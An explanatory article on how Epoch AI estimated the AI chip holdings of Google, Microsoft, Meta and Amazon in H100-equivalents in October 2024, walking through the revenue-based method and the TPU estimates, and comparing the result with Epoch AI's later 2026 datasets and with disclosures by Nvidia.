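# Epoch AI's estimates of how many AI chips the largest technology companies own

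## What Epoch AI counted and what it published in October 2024

On 9 October 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024). This short analysis estimated how much AI computing power the American technology companies Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon owned, based on their holdings of AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia sells most of these chips, and its flagship at the time was the H100. Google also designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Because the chips differ considerably in speed, Epoch AI converted all the holdings into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

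By this count, Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s from the start of 2022 to mid-2024. Microsoft was its largest customer, with roughly 500,000. Google bought fewer Nvidia chips, but its TPUs added the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s, bringing its total to around a million. *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*, a news report in The Decoder, quoted Epoch AI's conclusion that "Google probably has the most AI compute capacity of any single company."

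The midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI used for the four big cloud providers' shares of Nvidia's revenue add up to about 44 percent. More than half of Nvidia's chips therefore probably went to other buyers, including cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, AI developers such as xAI, Chinese technology companies, and governments. The Decoder also reported that most of the chips went to the four providers, which Epoch AI's ranges don't quite support.

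### The unit and the company figures

A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's. This speed depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers, and in 2024 Epoch used FP16, in which each number takes up 16 bits. At that precision, the H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second and its predecessor, the A100, reaches 312 trillion, so an A100 counts as 312 / 989, or 0.32 H100e. A company with 100,000 of each owns 200,000 chips, or about 132,000 H100e.

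The conversion matters for the company figures because other outlets repeated higher ones. Voronoi, a chart site, attributed to Epoch estimates of 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. The table compares those numbers with what Epoch AI's ranges imply if one applies each company's share of Nvidia's revenue to a total of 3 million.

| Holding | Implied by Epoch AI's ranges (H100e) | Voronoi |
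|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 520,000 (360,000 to 750,000) | 660,000 |
| Meta | about 320,000 (225,000 to 450,000) | 400,000 |
| Google, Nvidia chips only | about 250,000 (180,000 to 360,000) | 320,000 |
| Amazon | about 230,000 (150,000 to 360,000) | 290,000 |
| Google, TPUs only | at least 600,000 | 920,000 |

The central values are geometric means, and the ranges reflect only uncertainty about each company's share. The real uncertainty is wider because chip prices, and therefore the 3 million total, are also uncertain.

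Voronoi's Nvidia figures are all about a quarter higher, probably because they count every A100 as a whole H100. Counting that way raises Nvidia's total from about 3 million to about 3.8 million, and applying the same shares to the higher total gives almost exactly Voronoi's four numbers. The higher figures therefore appear to be chip counts mislabelled as H100e. Voronoi also describes 320,000 of Google's total as custom TPUs, but these must be Google's Nvidia chips, because Epoch put the TPUs alone at 600,000 or more.

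### Why anyone has to estimate

The owners seldom publish their chip counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI computing clusters based mostly on public reports, covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. It located about 43 percent of the H100s that public reports attributed to Meta, under 5 percent of Google's and none of Amazon's.

The survey's explanation is mostly about incentives. Announcing a huge cluster impresses investors but also shows rivals how much computing power a company has. Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise successful projects. Google kept its TPUs in its own data centers and had little reason to describe more than a few of its systems. The survey found fewer than 4 percent of the TPUs it assumed Google had made.

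Evidence from the seller's side is better but limited. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and has to disclose any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of it, though not by name. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a November 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why these shares can mislead. Nvidia's direct customers are mostly middlemen such as HPE and Dell, which build the chips into servers and sell the servers. The companies that end up with the chips are what Nvidia calls indirect customers, and Nvidia only estimates their shares, from purchase orders and internal sales data.

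The widely repeated figure that four customers brought in 46 percent of Nvidia's revenue refers to direct customers, so it is very weak evidence of who owns the chips. Nvidia did attribute about 19 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2024 (roughly calendar 2023) to one indirect customer. The post's author thinks this was Microsoft, which runs one of the largest public clouds, supplied OpenAI with its computing power and had no large stock of in-house chips to use instead. That is very likely right, but it is an inference, and Microsoft's ranking as Nvidia's largest customer depends on inferences like this one.

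### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed comes from a chip's data sheet, and chips doing real work fall well short of it. One commenter under *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, working out the size of a typical large training run, assumed that the chips would achieve 40 percent of their peak. The shortfall varies with the chip, the software and the job, so it does not cancel out in the H100e as it would if every chip fell short by the same fraction.

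The H100e measure doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory and faster access to it, and it counts as one H100e. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed. Yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that it roughly matches the H100 on some inference work (running a finished model rather than training one), because inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. The survey recommends measuring operations per second for training and memory bandwidth for inference.

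Software matters too. AMD's MI300X is faster than the H100 on paper, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training. The network that links the chips also matters, although the survey treats a poor network as fixable for perhaps 10 to 20 percent of a cluster's cost.

The conversion rate is debatable even between two generations of Nvidia chips. An H100 equals about 3.2 A100s by peak speed, but about 2.25 according to the LessWrong post. A million A100s would count as about 315,000 H100e at the first rate and about 444,000 at the second. The choice makes little difference to the 2024 estimate, because A100s contributed only about a tenth of Nvidia's total and the second rate would raise that total by about 4 percent.

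The bigger worry is inference, which has become a large part of what the chips do. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power at 8-bit precision had grown 2.6-fold. A count in H100e misses most of that difference, so it is best read as a rough measure of training capacity.

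Epoch AI has also changed the definition since 2024. Its newer dataset of chip owners compares chips at 8-bit precision, where the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. The A100 is also twice as fast at 8 bits, so its value stays at 0.32. A chip with no 8-bit mode is counted at its 16-bit speed, so it is worth about half as many H100e as under the 2024 definition.

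### Owning chips and using them

The analysis assigned each chip to its owner, which is often not the company using it. OpenAI rented its computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google, so neither company appears in the results under its own name. Epoch AI noted that Microsoft rented capacity from Oracle and smaller cloud companies in addition to the chips it owned.

The ranking therefore compares companies that own chips, not AI laboratories. In the estimate, "Google" means all of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, shares those chips with Google's other products and with outside customers of Google's cloud, including Anthropic, a direct competitor. Microsoft's half a million likewise included any chips it was renting to OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000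 at the end of 2024.

A company's total also doesn't show how large a model it could train, because owners spread their chips over many sites and jobs. The commenter on LessWrong estimated that the largest single clusters between mid-2023 and early 2024 had around 20,000 H100s, a small fraction of what Microsoft owned, and that the first clusters of 100,000 appeared later in 2024.

In the notes to its newer dataset, Epoch AI says it attributes ownership of chips informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, because outside investors or a data-center developer may own part of a cluster that people think of as one company's. It warns readers against using the figures for financial analysis.

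### Stock and flow

The October 2024 figures are stocks, meaning all the chips a company had accumulated by a certain date. Press reports more often give flows, meaning the chips a company bought in a particular year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* combines both in a table of chips owned at the end of 2024. Meta's entry is a stock of 350,000 H100s, while the entries for Amazon (200,000) and Google (170,000) cover only purchases during 2024. Comparing the three numbers directly therefore understates Amazon's and Google's holdings relative to Meta's.

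Epoch AI estimated the stock of chips by adding up ten quarters of Nvidia's sales, starting in early 2022. This left out older Nvidia chips, but the omission was small. In a separate series on Nvidia's cumulative production, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of all Nvidia chips in late 2021 was about 14 percent of its mid-2024 level.

Timing was a larger problem. In the same series, the total rose by 28 percent between the second and third quarters of 2024, and by the fourth quarter it was about 65 percent above the second. The mid-2024 estimate was therefore well out of date when Epoch AI published it in October. Quarterly shipments have since grown much larger. Broadcom, which produces TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counted as 2 million H100e under the newer 8-bit definition. That is two-thirds of what Nvidia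 sold in the ten quarters used for the 2024 estimate.

The count also includes chips that are not yet in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and Epoch AI notes that it can take weeks or months after delivery before the chips are running in a data center. Some of the 3 million H100e were presumably not yet in use in mid-2024.

### Scope

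Epoch AI covered four companies and two families of chips, Nvidia's and Google's. It left out AMD, whose quarterly revenue from AI chips had reached only about 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Intel, whose AI chip revenue was smaller still. It also left out the chips that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were designing for themselves, saying there was no public evidence of large-scale use. Amazon had by then said that it would offer clusters of up to 100,000 of its own Trainium chips.

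Epoch gave no separate figures for xAI, Oracle or CoreWeave, which it grouped under "Other". It added a figure for xAI in later work. The analysis also contained no company-by-company forecast. The projections for the end of 2025 that often circulate alongside it come from *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*. Its author found Epoch's estimate only after writing the post and expected that the two relied on much of the same evidence.

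## How the October 2024 estimate was calculated

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells, but it does publish its revenue, so Epoch AI worked backwards from the money. For each company, the calculation was:

*holding = data center revenue × fraction from chips ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip × company's share*

Nvidia's data center revenue includes sales of its AI chips and the networking equipment sold with them. Nvidia's accounts don't cover Google's TPUs, which needed a separate calculation.

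### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data center revenue came to $111.4 billion over the ten quarters from February 2022 to July 2024. Epoch AI split these quarters into two periods and assumed for simplicity that Nvidia sold only A100s in the first and only H100s in the second.

| | February 2022 to January 2023 (A100) | February 2023 to July 2024 (H100) |
|---|---|---|
| Data center revenue | $15.0 billion | $96.4 billion |
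| Fraction from chips | 70 to 83% | 81 to 86% |
| Chip revenue at the midpoint | $11.4 billion | $80.5 billion |
| Price per chip | $10,000 to $15,000 | $20,000 to $40,000 |
| Price at the midpoint | about $12,200 | about $28,300 |
| Chips sold | about 930,000 | about 2.85 million |
| H100e | about 0.29 million | about 2.85 million |

The midpoints are geometric means (the square root of low times high). The two periods add up to 3.14 million H100e, or roughly 3 million. More than 90% of that comes from the second period, so the A100 inputs have little effect on the total.

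There was little uncertainty about the fraction of Nvidia's data center revenue that came from chips. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2024 lists $22.6 billion of "compute" revenue out of $26.3 billion for data centers, or 86 percent. Its reported compute revenue for the whole second period adds up to $80.9 billion, almost exactly the figure in the table.

The price was much harder to determine. The notes to Epoch AI's later dataset of chip sales collect the main reports. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while the *Financial Times* reported in September that SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Part of the disagreement is over whether the price covers only the chip or also its share of the server. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight chips in an H100 server cost about $24,000 each, but that the whole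 server cost about $34,000 per chip. At $20,000 each, $80.5 billion buys 4 million H100s, but at $40,000 it buys only 2 million.

### Dividing the chips among the buyers

Epoch AI attributed 12 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, 7.5 to 15 percent to Meta, 6 to 12 percent to Google and 5 to 12 percent to Amazon. Google's and Amazon's ranges are easy to swap because they are nearly the same. Bloomberg's estimates from August 2024, which put Alphabet slightly ahead of Amazon, support giving Google the higher range. Voronoi's chart also supports this, but only if the 320,000 chips it labels as Google's TPUs are actually Google's Nvidia chips. That number is about a tenth higher than Amazon's 290,000, and the midpoints of the two ranges differ by the same proportion.

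The ranges are wide partly because the estimates behind them changed. In May 2024, Business Insider's *A single customer made up 19% of Nvidia's revenue last year* (2024) reported Bloomberg's supply-chain estimates that Microsoft accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue, Meta for 13 percent, and Amazon and Alphabet for about 6 percent each. By August, Bloomberg's estimates were 19 percent for Microsoft, 10 percent for Meta, 7 percent for Alphabet and 6 percent for Amazon, according to the notes to Epoch AI's newer dataset of chip owners.

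The bank UBS also gave a figure of 19 percent for Microsoft in May. Platformonomics (2024) arrived at 19 percent too, along with 22 percent for the last quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2024. Both based their figures on identifying Microsoft as the unnamed customer in Nvidia's disclosures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Nvidia's filings give only loose limits on how much each company bought. In the quarter to July 2024, four direct customers, identified only by letters, accounted for 14, 11, 11 and 10 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Direct customers are mostly server makers, while indirect customers are the companies that end up with the chips. Nvidia estimated that two indirect customers each accounted for at least 10 percent of revenue in that quarter, but that only one did over the half-year. This is consistent with Microsoft being well above 10 percent and a second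 company, plausibly Meta, being close to it.

*Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* gives a lower figure for Microsoft in 2024, 13 percent, and cites the same filing. This is apparently a misreading, because the 13 percent in the filing's customer disclosures is for one customer in the first half of *fiscal* 2024, a year earlier.

The last piece of evidence is a remark by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, that cloud service providers made up roughly 45 percent of data center revenue in the same quarter. The midpoints for the four companies add up to 44 percent, but the two figures cover different groups because Meta, one of the four, is not a cloud provider. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia beats projections, Blackwell on track* quotes Kress attributing the other half to "consumer Internet and enterprise companies", the group Meta belongs to.

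Without Meta, the midpoints add up to about 34 percent, which leaves 11 points of Kress's 45 percent for Oracle and any smaller clouds included in that figure. Epoch AI later put Oracle at roughly 5 percent for 2024. Either the smaller clouds bought a lot, or the ranges for Microsoft, Google and Amazon are a little too low.

### Two routes to Google's TPUs

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom and doesn't disclose how many, so Epoch AI combined two outside estimates, one of the number of chips manufactured and one of electrical power.

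The research firm TechInsights estimated that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023, according to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*. TechInsights based its analysis of Google's TPU business on Broadcom's custom-chip revenue and on how Google deploys the chips. Epoch AI matched the manufacturing volumes to the release dates of TPU versions to estimate how many of each version existed.

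The estimate depends on the mix of TPU versions as much as on their number. At 16-bit precision, the TPUv4 reaches 275 trillion operations per second, the cheaper v5e 197 trillion and the v5p 459 trillion. Two million TPUs are therefore equivalent to about 400,000 H100s if they are all v5e, 560,000 if they are all v4 and 930,000 if they are all v5p.

Epoch AI's inputs contain three volume ranges. One runs from 1.67 to 2.4 million chips, with a midpoint of 2 million, so it must be for 2023. The other two have midpoints of about 1.5 million and 1.2 million, and presumably cover 2022 and part of 2024. All three run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so they look narrower than the Nvidia ranges but are no more certain. As a 90% interval, the 2023 range would be about 1.4 to 2.9 million.

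The second method started from a September 2024 SemiAnalysis report, *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros). The report stated that Google had deployed "millions of liquid cooled TPUs" with more than one gigawatt of capacity. Epoch AI converted one gigawatt to about 650,000 H100e by assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4.

That conversion implies about 2.3 million TPUv4s drawing roughly 430 watts each. The chip's rated power is only about 170 watts, so servers, cooling and other overhead must account for the rest. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of the chips alone, the same gigawatt would correspond to about 1.6 million H100e.

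The 650,000 figure is more likely to be too low than too high, so "at least 600,000" was a cautious estimate. SemiAnalysis wrote "more than" a gigawatt and counted only liquid-cooled chips, and any TPUs more efficient than the v4 would provide more computing power for the same wattage. The manufacturing method also seems to give a higher figure. Its three volume midpoints add up to 4.7 million TPUs, or about 940,000 H100e even at the v5e's speed, though the total could be lower if many were older, slower chips.

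### From ranges to a 90% interval

Epoch AI treated the uncertain Nvidia inputs as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of each one follows a bell curve. A price is then as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it, and it can never fall below zero. The ends of each input's range are its 5th and 95th percentiles. A Monte Carlo model drew a random value for every input, calculated the holdings, and repeated this many times. The 90% interval is the middle 90% of the results.

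A hand calculation comes close to the same thing. Microsoft's midpoint share is 17.3 percent, which gives it about 540,000 of the 3.14 million H100e. To find the interval, first measure each input's spread as the logarithm of high over low, divided by 3.29 (the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles):

- Microsoft's share: ln(25/12) / 3.29 = 0.223
- H100 price: ln(40/20) / 3.29 = 0.211, reduced to 0.191 because only 91 percent of the total depends on it
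- everything else together: about 0.02

If the inputs are independent, the squares of these spreads add up, so the combined spread is √(0.223² + 0.191² + 0.02²), or about 0.294. The ends of the interval are then the middle value divided and multiplied by e^(1.645 × 0.294), or 1.62. For Microsoft, the interval is about 335,000 to 880,000. Setting every input to its worst or best value at once would give a wider range, 260,000 to 1.13 million, but the inputs are very unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction.

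| Nvidia chips owned by | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Middle value (H100e) | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 to 25% | 540,000 | 335,000 to 880,000 |
| Meta | 7.5 to 15% | 330,000 | 210,000 to 530,000 |
| Google | 6 to 12% | 270,000 | 165,000 to 425,000 |
| Amazon | 5 to 12% | 240,000 | 140,000 to 415,000 |

Microsoft's share accounts for about 57 percent of the variance in its estimate and the H100 price for about 42 percent, so the other inputs matter little. Knowing the exact price would only reduce the uncertainty factor from 1.62 to about 1.45, because the share would still be unknown.

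All four companies' chip counts use the same price, so an error in it would change them all by the same proportion. If H100s sold for $25,000 on average, every Nvidia holding in the table would rise by about 12 percent and the order would stay the same. An error in one company's share would change that company's count but not the total, so some other buyer would have correspondingly more or fewer chips.

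Google's first place is therefore less sensitive to errors in price than to errors in share. Even at $20,000 per H100, Microsoft would have about 750,000 H100e and Google about 970,000, counting Google's TPUs as 600,000. But if Microsoft's share were 25 percent and Google's 6 percent, both would have just under 800,000 without any change to the estimated price.

### Which way the shortcuts lean

Most of the simplifications probably make the estimates of the four companies' holdings too low. The main ones that make them too high are counting server parts as chips and treating cheaper chips as H100s, though much of the error from the second affects the figures for other buyers.

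Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, and the full price of the non-networking parts is counted as compute revenue. Dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore overestimates the number of chips. The notes to Epoch AI's sales dataset cite an estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in about 20 percent of data center revenue, which would put the non-chip parts at under 10 percent. The overcount should be smaller still, because some of the reported H100 prices already include server parts.

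The calculation assigns spending in each period to a single chip, although Nvidia was still selling A100s in 2023 and had begun shipping H100s in late 2022. The resulting errors are small and partly cancel. At the midpoint prices, a billion dollars buys about 26,000 H100e of A100s or 35,000 H100e of H100s, so each billion assigned to the wrong chip shifts the total by about 10,000 H100e.

The H20, the slowed-down chip for China, is a worse fit. It cost about $12,000 in 2024 and had roughly a seventh of the H100's speed, so a billion dollars of H20s provides only about 12,000 H100e. Epoch AI later estimated that H20s made up about 13 percent of sales from February 2024. Counting them as H100s would have added roughly 130,000 H100e, or 4 percent, to the 3.14 million. But the four American companies had no reason to buy H20s, so nearly all of this excess falls under Chinese customers in the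 "Other" category.

TechInsights counted 3.8 million Nvidia data center GPUs shipped in 2023, according to CRN, whereas the revenue method gives about 1.4 million H100s for nearly the same twelve months. Nvidia's compute revenue averages only about $10,000 per chip if divided among 3.8 million chips, so many of them must have been cheaper than the H100. Epoch AI argues that the chip mix matters little if cheaper chips offer similar speed per dollar. That assumption is reasonable for discounted A100s but doesn't hold for the H20.

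Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming cards that cloud companies have little use for. The model applied its shares to data center chips. Data centers accounted for 77 percent of Nvidia's revenue over the ten quarters and 88 percent in the last one, so a company with 19 percent of total revenue had between 21 and 25 percent of data center revenue. Microsoft's range just about covers that, but its midpoint of 17.3 percent is clearly low if Bloomberg's August figure was right. The same correction raises the other three companies' shares.

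The estimate used the same price for every buyer. SemiAnalysis reported that the largest buyers paid 5 to 10 percent less for servers than smaller cloud companies did. If the discount is *d* and the large buyers' share of the market is *h*, Epoch AI's later notes show that large buyers get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. If *h* is one half, discounts of 5 to 10 percent give them 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar.

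The companies that pay Nvidia can be very different from those that own the chips, because some chips are sold through resellers. In the quarter to July 2024, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore $5.6 billion, nearly a fifth of its revenue, but shipped an insignificant amount there. If a company buys both directly and through server makers, an estimate that counts only its direct purchases will be too low. Epoch AI treated this as a reason the true shares might be higher. The effect on Microsoft may be slight, because the 19 percent matches Nvidia's own estimate for an indirect customer, which already includes purchases through middlemen.

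The October 2024 estimate left out AMD chips. AMD's AI chip revenue was only about 4 percent of Nvidia's, but a few buyers took most of those chips, so the omission matters more for them. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, and Microsoft bought about 30 percent. Epoch AI treats these shares as high-end estimates. AMD's AI chip revenue reached about $1 billion a quarter that year, and half of that is $500 million. By comparison, Meta's midpoint share implies that it spent roughly $2.4 billion on Nvidia chips in the quarter to July. The proportional error in Meta's total stock of chips would be smaller, because AMD's sales had only recently reached this level. Amazon bought few if any AMD chips, so its missing computing power would be its own Trainium chips, which the model counted as zero.

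## How later disclosures and recounts compare with the 2024 estimate

Epoch AI has since redone the count in much more detail. In January 2026 it released AI Chip Sales, a dataset that estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold per quarter since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists five manufacturers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI later added the Chinese designer Cambricon. In April it released a second dataset, AI Chip Owners, which divides the same chips among the largest American cloud and technology companies, xAI, and Chinese customers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

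| | October 2024 estimate | 2026 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Nvidia and Google | Six, including AMD and Amazon |
| Nvidia's chip mix | A100s for one year, then H100s | Seven groups of chips, split by quarter |
| Price of an H100 | $20,000 to $40,000 | $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025 |
| TPUs | Manufacturing volumes and electrical power | Google's spending at Broadcom, divided by a modelled price |
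| Precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |

For most owners of Nvidia chips, the second dataset still multiplies Nvidia's sales by an estimated share. The two exceptions are xAI, whose figure is based on the capacity of its Memphis data centers, and CoreWeave, whose figure is based on its own filings. CoreWeave reported having 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later.

Nvidia and Amazon have also disclosed some actual chip counts. These are better tests than the recounts, which reuse many of the 2024 sources.

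### Nvidia's total

The quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to 2.62 million H100e of Nvidia chips through June 2024. The original estimate ran to late July. Adding a third of the next quarter to cover that month gives 2.90 million, which is close to the published "roughly 3 million" and about 8 percent below the 3.14 million given by the midpoints of the 2024 inputs. The change in precision doesn't affect this comparison.

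The two counts are nearly identical for the first year, at about 0.3 million, but for the 18 months from February 2023 the recount gives 2.6 million and the original 2.85 million. About half of that gap comes from H20s that the original counted as H100s. Most of the rest comes from the recount's higher H100 price for 2023 and its small deduction for software and cloud revenue.

This comparison is a weak test because both counts start from the same Nvidia revenue. Their agreement shows that simplifying the chip mix caused little error, but both counts could easily share an error in the average price.

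Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided a better check in his October 2025 keynote, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers over the generation's "entire life" and had already shipped 6 million Blackwells. He counted two GPUs in each Blackwell package, so the 6 million Blackwells equal 3 million chips by Epoch AI's count. Both of Huang's figures exclude China.

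| Shipped through October 2025, outside China | Huang | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million |

Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure. Higher prices lower the estimated number of chips, so the close match between the Hopper figures is partly a result of that adjustment. Blackwell is a better test of the revenue method, and the model's Blackwell estimate was 15 percent too low. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high or that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

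Huang gave a total for the whole Hopper generation, not a mid-2024 figure, so applying it to the original estimate requires an assumption. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold about 2.4 million of the 4.3 million Hoppers by July 2024. If the true total was exactly 4 million and the overcount was spread evenly, Nvidia's total for the original period falls from 2.9 million to about 2.7 million H100e, which is still only a tenth below "roughly 3 million". The true Hopper count may have been above 4 million, because executives are more likely to round sales down than up, and because Huang said at one point that the numbers left out "China and Asia", which might mean more than China alone.

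The average price is harder to reconcile. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported that Hopper had brought in $100 billion from "four billion" chips (an obvious slip for 4 million), or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, excluding networking. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, more than a chief executive would be likely to round down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million.

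Some of the extra $26 billion may be server parts, software or the L40, a cheaper data center chip that Epoch AI doesn't count separately. The $25,000 average covers a period in which prices fell, so the 2024 midpoint of about $28,300 may not have been too high for the earlier years.

### The customers' shares

Epoch AI now estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024, Meta for 11 percent, and Amazon and Google for 8 percent each. All four shares are within the ranges used in the original estimate, and only Microsoft's is far from the midpoint of its range.

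| | Share in 2024 (midpoint) | Later share | Nvidia holdings estimated in 2024 (H100e) | Same period, later data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 17% | 21% | 540,000 | about 590,000 |
| Meta | 11% | 11% | 330,000 | about 310,000 |
| Google | 8% | 8% | 270,000 | about 220,000 |
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 240,000 | about 220,000 |

The last column applies the later shares to Nvidia's sales through July 2024, excluding chips made for China and adding 4.5 percent for the discount that large buyers get. These figures may be too low because the shares are fractions of all data center revenue, which includes sales of the chips made for China. Those chips brought in about 11 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue in the period. Correcting for this would raise each holding by about an eighth, and Microsoft's to about 660,000. Every figure would still be well inside the original 90% intervals.

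The later shares rely on much of the same evidence as the 2024 estimate, which also used Bloomberg as its main source. Epoch AI averaged estimates from Bloomberg and Omdia, then divided by 0.88 to convert shares of Nvidia's total revenue into shares of data center revenue. In January 2025, Bloomberg attributed 19 percent of total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google, very similar to the figures it had published the previous August. Microsoft's share rose mainly because the 2024 model had not converted its share of total revenue into a share of data center revenue.

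Omdia, a separate firm that counts chips, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000 (Fortune, 2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* also reports about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla together.

Epoch AI rescaled Omdia's counts so that the four companies and Oracle, at 125,000 chips, added up to 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue, roughly in line with Bloomberg. Omdia's counts therefore affected the proportions between the companies but not their combined total. Without rescaling, the counts equal 18 percent of Epoch AI's total of 2.67 million Hoppers for Microsoft, 8 percent for Meta, 7 percent for Amazon and 6 percent for Google. These are all lower than the shares Epoch AI chose, possibly because Omdia's figures, which appeared in December, covered only part of the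 year.

By contrast, a slide from Nvidia's March 2025 keynote shows 1.3 million Hoppers for the four largest American cloud providers in 2024 (Nvidia, 2025). If those are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, Omdia's counts for them add up to only 975,000. The slide's figure is 49 percent of the Hoppers in Epoch AI's table, while Epoch AI's shares for the same four companies total about 42 percent. Because the slide's figure comes from the seller rather than outside analysts, it is decent evidence that the later shares are a little low for the cloud companies.

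However, the slide's figures may include orders as well as sales. It also shows 3.6 million Blackwells "so far", which Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported as chips sold in 2025. Even halving that number to allow for two GPUs per chip leaves 1.8 million, while Epoch AI's table has only about 720,000 Blackwells sold to all customers by the end of March. The Blackwell figure therefore presumably includes orders. The Hopper figure is less likely to include them because it covers a finished year, but the slide doesn't make this clear.

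Capital spending provides another rough check for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI found that its estimated shares imply Nvidia purchases equal to about 30 percent of each company's capital spending in 2024, up sharply from before the AI boom. That is plausible, but so are shares a few points higher or lower. The same check led Epoch AI to raise Meta's share to about 13 percent for 2025, because a share of 11 percent would imply that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia during an AI buildout. Epoch AI also raised Amazon's and Google's shares to about 9 percent each and left Microsoft's at 21 percent.

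### Meta's target

Meta is the only one of the four that published a target for its own holdings, and it never confirmed that it reached it. In March 2024, it wrote that it was "aiming" to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, as part of a portfolio with computing power equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s (Meta, 2024).

Epoch AI treats Meta's plan as a purchase of about 340,000 Hoppers during 2024, which would be 12.5 percent of that year's sales. But Meta's post describes what it would own at the end of the year, including H100s bought in 2023, so 12.5 percent is better read as an upper limit.

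The later data make the H100 part of the target look achievable. Eleven percent of the 890,000 H100s sold in 2023 is about 98,000. Adding Omdia's 224,000 for 2024 gives about 320,000. Using 11 percent of Epoch AI's 2024 total instead of Omdia's figure gives about 390,000.

Whether Meta reached its 600,000 target is harder to judge, because the answer depends largely on its AMD chips. Meta's 11 percent share comes to about 480,000 H100e of Nvidia chips by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's high-end assumption that Meta bought half of AMD's MI300Xs would add 215,000, for a total of about 700,000. The original estimate of 330,000 for mid-2024 is consistent with either outcome, given how quickly Meta was buying.

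### Google's TPUs

The recount of TPUs starts from what Google pays Broadcom. In fiscal 2024, Broadcom took in $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking, and it said custom AI chips were about 65 to 70 percent of this. Meta, the other main customer, spent $987 million, which is public because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending from the custom chip revenue leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

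To turn dollars into chips, Epoch AI estimated what each TPU version costs Broadcom to make and added Broadcom's profit:

*price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's margin)*

At a margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The calculated median prices are about $2,700 for the v5e and $6,000 for the v5p.

The resulting table adds up to about 470,000 H100e from late 2022 through June 2024, and 650,000 through September. The second total matches, partly by luck, the one Epoch AI derived in 2024 from SemiAnalysis's September report on TPU power.

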